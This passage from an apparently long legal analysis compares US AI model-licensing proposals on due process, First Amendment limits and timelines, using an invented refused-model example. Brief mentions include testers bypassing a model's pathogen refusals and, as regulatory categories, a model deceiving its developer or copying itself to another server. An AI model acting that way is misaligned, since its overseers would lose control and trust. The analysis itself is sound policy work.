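The designations also show that a duty to give reasons achieves little if officials can meet it with stock wording. In the California case, Hegseth had ruled out milder measures by merely repeating the statutory words. A drafter could require the official to name each alternative considered and explain why it would fail, and could provide that an order without this explanation lapses after a few days. The statute needs to state that consequence because a court might not impose it. In *Hesai*, the court found that the government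 had denied due process but left the designation in place while the Pentagon tried again. A developer could win a similar ruling while its model stayed off the market.

The official who assesses the risk should have no other business with the developer. The government will often be both a customer and a regulator of the same developer, and Michael's double role weakened the Pentagon's case in California. A bill could bar anyone negotiating a contract with a developer from taking part in that developer's license decision.

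Courts will probably defer to a licensing agency's predictions about dangerous models, but how much they defer will depend on the license criteria. Words such as "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" gave the Pentagon broad discretion, and a criterion such as "risk to national security" would give a licensing agency even more. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argued that courts should separate genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. Narrow criteria like the Romney bill's would help courts tell them apart, because it is harder for an agency to invent a test result than a loss of trust.

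Developers would have a retaliation claim even if a licensing bill didn't mention one. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because a regulator can't use its power over licensed companies to punish speech. But few officials will announce their motives as openly as Trump and Hegseth did. An agency that can point to a failed safety test will also usually persuade a judge that it would have refused the license anyway.

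Congress could protect developers better by listing the reasons officials may not use to act against them. In July a defense appropriation bill included language to stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A licensing bill could bar officials from considering a developer's public statements, political activity or refusal of a government contract. It would need an exception for statements about the model's safety, since false claims to users or regulators are a good reason to look more closely.

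These protections would do little if officials could use export controls instead. Commerce could avoid the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause by citing foreign policy, and the 2018 law would then exempt its action from APA review. Congress has good reasons to preserve export controls for their purpose of keeping technology from foreign rivals. But it could still require ordinary court review of any control on a general-purpose model that in practice stops the model's release to Americans.

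## Whether a model license is an unlawful restraint on speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." Mowshowitz quoted the remark as an example of critics raising false alarms, though he conceded that such critics often point to real problems. Any law that requires a company to get permission before releasing a language model could face the same objection.

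A prior restraint forbids speech before it takes place. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have allowed a ban only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Requiring a license to speak is also a prior restraint, but courts accept some licensing laws if they set clear standards and give quick access to a judge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) put AI licensing in this more tolerated group and expect courts to uphold it.

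Duffield's charge holds only if a license restricts speech, and even then much depends on the government's reason for the restriction. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail that test. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

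### Code, weights and training

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a federal export license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the license rules were a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion and included too few safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it ruled. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) notes that *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force. People in Silicon Valley still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

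Later courts agreed that code is speech but allowed some regulation of its function. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, reasoned similarly about copy protection in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022).

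Weights are harder to describe as speech. Rozenshtein argues that they mainly tell a computer what to do, and that even a skilled engineer can't read an idea in billions of numbers. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data, not instructions. In this view, weights encode the text that developers choose for training, just as an image file encodes a picture that nobody can see in the raw numbers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size or distribution of language models.

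Paradis is right that a file can be speech even if nobody can read it in raw form. But unlike an image file, which contains a particular picture, the weights of a general model convey no particular message. A court would probably treat them as a tool if the license concerned weapons. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against a license that depended on the political slant of the training data.

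Permits for chips and training runs have the least to do with speech, since they regulate what a company does with its computers. A court might not apply any First Amendment test to them.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models renewed interest in these questions. The Cato Institute argued that such controls can harm free speech more than official pressure against particular kinds of speech. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, urged lawyers to find cases that would test whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

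### What a model writes

Developers' best Supreme Court authority is *Moody v. NetChoice*. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression, even when algorithms carry out the choices, and that a state can't override those choices to get a better balance of views. A license that required a "balanced" chatbot would conflict with that rule. But the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, concurring, asked whether a platform's owners still make a protected choice if they let an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful".

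In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a chatbot's answers usually express nobody's views. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about it. In a longer article, Salib argues that no one communicates when a generative model produces text. Mark and Scher respond that the user communicates, using the model as a tool.

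Users also have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. This right might apply to a chatbot's answers even if the answers are nobody's speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech and whether users have a right to receive it. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" and criticized the company for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" would be speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, MTSU's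 First Amendment website reported.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticized the ruling. The ruling is also weak authority because a single trial judge issued it before either side had gathered evidence. midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review it. Another federal court may soon have to address the issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a case in which a woman says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

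In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors. The judge treated a personalized feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that this protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. The government could argue that a chatbot also just responds to its user, but the comparison is loose because a chatbot composes new sentences and its developer has trained it to favor some answers over others.

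Even Salib and colleagues agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional. A court is therefore unlikely to hold that licensing a language model doesn't involve speech at all, and the level of scrutiny it applies will probably matter more than whether it calls the license a restraint on speech.

### What it says or what it can do

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. It applied what became the intermediate test, reasoning that the government wanted to keep the draft system working and that the ban wasn't aimed at his message. Salib and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety rules. They point out that a state with a dry climate may ban outdoor fires even if the ban prevents protesters from burning effigies.

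The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent precedent for the government. Congress had banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. It accepted Congress's prediction that China might collect data on 170 million American users, even without proof that China had done so. Courts could defer similarly to a forecast that a model might help someone build a weapon. However, the Court stressed that its holding was narrow, and Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral.

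One part of the *TikTok* reasoning favors developers. The Court found the law content-neutral partly because TikTok couldn't escape it by changing what appeared on the platform. An AI developer often could escape a ban by training its model to refuse certain questions. If a model fails a safety test because it explains how to make a nerve agent, the government is objecting to the information in the answer, which looks like a content-based restriction.

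*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that such a restriction can survive. A federal law barred Americans from giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, and an organization wanted to teach two of them peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted speech because of its content and applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s, but it upheld the law without requiring proof that an attack was coming. However, the ban covered only speech to those groups or coordinated with them, whereas anyone can use a released model.

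A model's own actions are easier to regulate. A rule against a model breaking into a hospital's network or copying itself to another server restricts conduct, even though the model acts by producing text.

| What a license controls | Is it speech? | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training runs | Probably not, though choosing the training text might be | None or intermediate |
| Source code | Yes, under *Junger* and *Corley* | Intermediate, if the rule targets what the code does |
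| Weights | Unsettled | None or intermediate for Rozenshtein, strict for Paradis |
| Harmful actions by a model | Probably not | None or intermediate |
| Dangerous information in a model's answers | Unsettled, but users have a claim to receive it | Possibly strict |

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most AI proposals now circulating, such as bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice, would fail strict scrutiny. Preventing mass-casualty weapons is a far stronger interest than the ones those bans serve, so a license narrowly limited to that purpose would have a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny.

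### The Freedman safeguards

If a license does restrict speech because of its content, the procedure matters as much as the reason. The rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, while admitting that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a censorship system needs three safeguards:

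- The censor must go to court and bear the burden of proving that the law may forbid the film.
- Any restraint before a court decides must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
- The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland's system had none of them. In the only reported case that showed the timing, the first court decision took four months and the appeal took six. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative process and didn't provide for a prompt ruling by a judge.

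As written, none of the AI drafts would pass *Freedman*. They generally make the developer sue, and the judge decides only whether the agency acted reasonably. But later cases limit the *Freedman* rule.

*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) involved permits for gatherings of more than 50 people in city parks. The Court unanimously held that *Freedman*'s procedural requirements don't apply to a content-neutral permit system for a public forum, though the city still needed adequate standards and effective court review. The reasoning seems broad enough to cover a model license based on neutral safety tests, but a developer would argue that a model is not a public forum like a park.

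In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), an adult bookstore challenged a Colorado city's licensing law. The Court agreed that the store was entitled to a prompt court decision, not just prompt access to a court, but held that ordinary state procedures were sufficient. It reached this conclusion because the city's criteria were fairly objective and unrelated to the books' content, and because it trusted judges to move faster when delay threatened speech. A court might treat an AI license with a numerical test the same way, but a requirement that safeguards be "adequate" is less objective than the city's criteria.

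The Court in *Freedman* also suggested letting distributors submit a film early enough for the courts to decide the case before its scheduled opening. Similarly, an agency could accept an application while the developer is still testing its model, so that much of any dispute is resolved by the planned release date.

### The mayor and the newsracks

A separate rule limits official discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper racks on public property, on terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court struck down that power 4–3, without waiting for the mayor to refuse anyone. A newspaper that must reapply to the same official every year may soften its criticism of him, and a court can't see the criticism it chose not to print.

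The newspaper could sue without applying for a permit, but this is allowed only when the licensed activity is closely connected to speech. The Court contrasted newsrack permits with building permits, which a mayor could also abuse but which rarely work as a tool of censorship. Someone refused a building permit has to prove actual retaliation.

A permit to install chips is much like a building permit, but permission to offer a chatbot to the public looks more like permission to place a newsrack, because people use chatbots to read and write.

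### Three clauses under these tests

The reputation factor in the 2024 model act is the easiest part to challenge. The act does not define a good reputation, and developers would need new permits for each model, so they would have reason to avoid offending the agency. If *Lakewood* applies to deployment permits, a court would probably strike the word "reputation" and leave the rest of the rubric. The agency could prevent this with a binding rule that limits the word to documented safety violations, since *Lakewood* accepts limits that an agency has formally imposed on itself. Duffield's description fits this factor fairly well, but not the hardware and training permits.

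The act's tier for extremely high-concern systems has another weakness. Salib and colleagues say that standards that officials had purposely set too high for anyone to meet would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

The Romney bill's list of five risks gives officials little room to punish a company for its opinions, so it should easily pass *Lakewood*. Its baseline also makes it more narrowly tailored, because information a person could get without a covered model doesn't count against the developer. The law in *Holder* similarly allowed people to share general knowledge but not specialized skills. The cyber category is the most open to challenge, since students and security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. A ban would be safer in court if the Under Secretary tied it to serious attacks rather than hacking advice in general.

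The Romney bill's procedure is weaker than its criteria because a ban lasts until the developer persuades someone to lift it. If a court applied *Freedman*, the bill would fail unless the government had to defend the ban promptly before a judge. Adding a 95-day wait before release would make the procedure even weaker, because even Chicago's 50 to 57 days were too long without a prompt court decision.

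The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have better standards and put the burden of proof on the Secretary, at least in the agency hearing. But a provisional order can last 45 days, and during that time courts can hear only certain constitutional claims. That is a problem under *Freedman*, and possibly under *Thomas*, which requires effective court review even for a neutral permit. The bill's exception for constitutional claims doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order suppresses speech, though a judge would probably allow it. Congress could remove the doubt by naming First Amendment claims in the exception and setting a deadline of a few days for a first ruling.

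### Open weights and hosted services

Posting weights for anyone to download resembles publishing, and a developer would rely on *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Rozenshtein answers that most people use models through a company's website, so a limit on distributing weights leaves them free to use AI. The government also has a better reason to act before an open release than before almost any other release, because it can't recall the copies afterward. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

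An order to shut down a hosted service, which the company runs on its own computers, affects everyone who reads and writes with it. In *TikTok*, the Court accepted that banning a popular platform burdens its users' expression. A hosted model also leaves the government more options after release, because the developer can block one kind of request, cut off suspicious accounts or withdraw the model within hours. A court applying strict scrutiny would ask why those steps weren't enough, and one applying intermediate scrutiny would expect some evidence that officials had considered them. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring advance approval only for open releases of the most dangerous models and relying on narrow stop orders for hosted ones.

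## One refused model under each proposal

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and officials think its safeguards are too weak. The proposals would handle this dispute very differently, which is easiest to see by running one example through all of them. The example uses invented facts:

- A company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At the chip price and speed assumed above for the 2025 model act, the computing cost about $420 million.
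- The company has earned $9 billion over the past three years, mostly from an earlier model of similar size, and has spent $12 billion on AI development.
- It plans to run the model on its own servers and keep the weights private.
- The model normally refuses to help with dangerous pathogens. In the company's own tests, however, testers got past the refusals in 30 of 100 attempts, and the model then solved laboratory problems that no public source explains.
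- The company believes it can catch misuse by monitoring accounts. Officials disagree.

Assume also that the proposal in question is law and that its agency is up and running.

### Whether officials could stop the release

Under the Romney bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce could ban the model. The bill allows a ban if a model poses insufficiently mitigated biological risks to national security, and these test results fit that criterion well. The bill doesn't mention a hearing, and the APA doesn't require one by default, but the bill entitles the company to an explanation. The company could sell the model during the review unless the Secretary had made a rule against it.

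A three-judge panel could also refuse the model under the 2024 model act. The weak safeguards would lower the application's score, but high scores on security and monitoring might make up for them. The company couldn't sell the model without a permit. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the act doesn't mention a hearing, so the default is a written refusal with brief reasons.

The 2025 model act would also require a permit, and an auditor would first have to find the safeguards adequate. But the act exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, so this $420 million model would need no permit if that limit applies to each model separately. The Center for AI Policy's announcement doesn't mention hearings, deadlines or appeals. By default, the agency could refuse by letter within a reasonable time, and the company could sue in a federal district court.

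The outcome under the 2023 framework is less certain. All four license conditions in the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office concern the company's programs, so officials would have to argue that an adequate risk management program would have stopped this model. The framework doesn't address the hearing, the deadline or the appeal, so the same defaults apply. It also doesn't expressly forbid sales while an application is pending, although a licensing law presumably would.

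S. 2938 gives officials no power to refuse a model when the company that developed it takes part in the Energy Department's program. The Department must tell the company what risks it finds, but the company could still release the model. The bill has no provisions on hearings or appeals. If the Department declared that the company wasn't participating, the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it couldn't lawfully sell the model in the meantime.

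The FRONTIER Act has no routine approval step either. The company is large enough to need a licensed auditor, who would report the weakness. The company could still go ahead, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop it only with an emergency order based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act's text on Representative Lori Trahan's website excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If a competitor's model below the 10^26 threshold gave the same laboratory advice, that advice would raise the baseline and weaken the case for a ban under the Romney bill, but it wouldn't trigger the FRONTIER Act's exclusion.

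The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials no power to refuse a model, and Section 9 would bar states from requiring a certification or other approval, on catastrophic-risk grounds, before a model's release. The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported, but it would let the federal government block an unsafe model. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also debating whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The company in the example would offer its account monitoring as proof, and the outcome would depend on a definition of "reasonable" that nobody had published.

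Officials couldn't issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act at this stage, because those orders depend on an incident and none has happened yet. Senator Warner's S. 5061 would require the company to hand over the model's weights at least 21 days before release, but it is unclear whether officials could then block the release.

### Counting the days

The Romney bill has the most detailed timetable for an ordinary refusal. If everyone in the government takes the maximum time and the company appeals at once, it runs as follows:

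1. On day 0, the Under Secretary accepts the company's notice.
2. By day 90, the Under Secretary finishes the review.
3. By day 95, the company learns of the ban and appeals to the Secretary of Commerce.
4. By day 185, the Secretary decides.

The total is 90 + 5 + 90 = 185 days. If the company first asks the Under Secretary for a re-review, it must wait up to 90 more days for that review and 5 more for the result before it appeals, which brings the total to 90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days. Neither total includes the time the company takes to prepare its filings or any time before the Under Secretary accepts the notice.

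The company may be able to avoid the longer route by requesting the re-review and the appeal on the same day, which nothing in the bill prevents. It would then have both answers by day 190. It could also skip both and sue as soon as it learns of the ban.

These totals assume that the Secretary's 90 days run from the company's request. The U.S. Congress text is ambiguous because "within 90 days" comes right after the mention of that request. It could mean that the company has 90 days to make the request, which would leave the Secretary with no deadline.

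How long the model stays off the market depends on when the company releases it. If the company waits for the result, the model could be off the market for all 185 days. If the company releases the model on day 0, as the text seems to allow, it could sell the model for up to 95 days before the ban, and the model could then be off the market for 90 days while the company waits for the Secretary.

The 2024 model act looks much faster, with a target of 60 days for the panel's decision. But the company can't sell the model during those 60 days or during an appeal, and Mowshowitz mentions no deadline for the appeals board. The deployment permit is the last of four permits. If the company applied for one at a time and each panel took 60 days, the reviews alone would take 240 days, though most of that time would pass before the model was finished.

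An order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect the day the company receives it, so the company has a reason to request a hearing immediately. If it applies that day, the Secretary must decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses by day 37 unless a final order replaces it. If it waits until day 10, the last day to apply, the provisional order can last until day 45. A final order issued just before day 45 would keep the model off the market until about day 135, not counting renewals.

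The 2023 framework, the 2025 model act's announcement and S. 2938 contain no deadline for deciding whether this company may release its model. By default, the APA requires a decision within a reasonable time.

### If the danger appears after release

In a second version of the case, the company's tests find nothing wrong, no official objects, and the model goes on sale. Two months later, a university laboratory finds a way past the model's refusals and gets the same dangerous advice, but nobody has been hurt.

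Under the Romney bill, officials could do very little at this point, because only a developer's notice can start a review. If the company retrained the model to fix the problem, the new version might count as a new model and need its own evaluation and notice, a review the company would avoid by leaving the flaw alone.

Officials would have similar trouble under the 2023 framework if the company still maintained its four programs. The framework calls for "safety brakes" in high-risk uses, but its examples are notice and human review when AI makes decisions about people, not a way to shut a model down. It would also create a public database of significant adverse incidents and let people sue over harm. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could test the model again and report to Congress, but it couldn't order a withdrawal. The company would have to keep cooperating to keep selling the model,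 because the bill counts continued access as deployment.

Under the 2024 model act, officials could suspend the permit, seize the weights or halt the company's work. The Administrator could apparently do this before the President got involved. Green-Lowe wrote that the emergency powers lapse after two months without presidential approval, correcting Chilson, who had said six months. If the model later caused harm, the company would also face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The company couldn't argue in its defense that nobody had foreseen the misalignment.

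The 2025 model act also has emergency powers, and a company that had followed the rules could presumably claim compensation for a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers this case, but the Secretary might not hear about the problem quickly. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The bill's definition includes theft or alteration of the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's deception of its developer, but not a successful bypass that hurts nobody. The company's auditor would have to alert the Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no deadline for the auditor to make that finding or for the Secretary to act on the alert. An emergency order could be narrow, for example blocking answers on certain biology topics until the company repaired the refusals.

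The AI Kill Switch Act still wouldn't apply. If an attacker then used the advice to kill 12 people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could try to invoke the clause covering unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people. The company would reply that a person, not the system, had caused the deaths.

If the clause did apply, the company would have 15 days to report the incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Officials could order a shutdown before receiving that report, and the company would have only 48 hours to contest the order. The text from the U.S. House also requires companies to be able to suspend access for a single account or pattern of use, so officials could start with a milder measure than a full shutdown.

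The main power in the Senate draft, as reported, is to block releases, so the draft might not cover a model already on sale. A continuing power to demand proof of reasonable care could partly address this.

### The proposals side by side

The row on the 2024 model act is based on Mowshowitz's review, and the row on the 2025 act is based on the Center for AI Policy's announcement. Where a text does not cover a point, the table gives the APA default.

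| Proposal | Criteria | Decision-maker | Hearing | Deadline | Emergency power | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Four company safety programs | Independent oversight body | Silent. APA: written refusal, no hearing | Silent. APA: reasonable time | Silent. APA: none | Silent. APA: federal district court | No amounts; enforcement and private suits |
| 2024 model act | Score on a rubric | Panel of three judges | Silent. APA: written refusal, no hearing | 60-day target | Yes, including a general moratorium | Appeals board, then court | 10 to 25 years for training after a refusal or defying an emergency order; 6 months to a year for using a frontier model without a permit |
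| Romney bill, 2024 | Insufficiently mitigated biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber risk | Under Secretary of Commerce | Silent. APA: none required | 90 days, plus 5 for notice | Silent. APA: none | Secretary of Commerce; silent on courts. APA: federal district court | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years for knowingly deploying a banned model |
| 2025 model act | Adequate safeguards, confirmed by an auditor | Frontier AI Administration | Silent. APA: written refusal, no hearing | Silent. APA: reasonable time | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties | Silent. APA: federal district court | Silent. APA: none |
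| S. 2938, 2025 | Participation and disclosure only | Secretary of Energy | Silent. APA: none required | Silent. APA: reasonable time | Silent. APA: none | Silent. APA: federal district court | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, after a provisional order | Decision within 30 days of applying | Yes, effective on service | District court in Washington, then D.C. Circuit | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years for willful violations |
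| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | A past incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Silent. APA: none required | 5 days to answer a petition | Yes, after an incident | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Unsafe model; duty of care | Unsettled | No text | No text | No text | Federal court | No text |

Only the two model acts clearly combine advance approval with a power to withdraw a dangerous model later. The Romney bill works best when officials find the danger before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can issue orders before or after release, but either way they must show that a catastrophe is imminent.

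The company would have the strongest hearing rights in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to share its evidence with the company and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, while none of the proposals for ordinary refusals clearly requires a hearing. A company refused a permit after two months of review could therefore have less chance to answer the evidence than one whose model the government shut down overnight. The two House bills are also the only ones that name the court where a developer would challenge the government's decision.

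Official delay would help the company under some proposals and hurt it under others. If officials never answered, the company could sell the model under the Romney bill, but the model would stay off the market under both model acts, assuming it needed a permit under the 2025 act. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse, while an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would continue because an unanswered petition fails. A short deadline therefore helps a company much more if the company gets the result it wants when officials miss it.

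The fines also differ greatly. If the company defied the government for 30 days, it would owe at most $30 million under the Romney bill and at least $30 million, with no upper limit, under S. 2938. It could owe up to $300 million under the FRONTIER Act and up to $600 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. Only the Romney bill's fine is certain to be less than the roughly $250 million the company earns in a month. The Romney bill relies more on the threat of prison for anyone who knowingly releases a banned model. S. 2938 has no prison term, and its fine is for failing to cooperate, regardless of how dangerous the model is.
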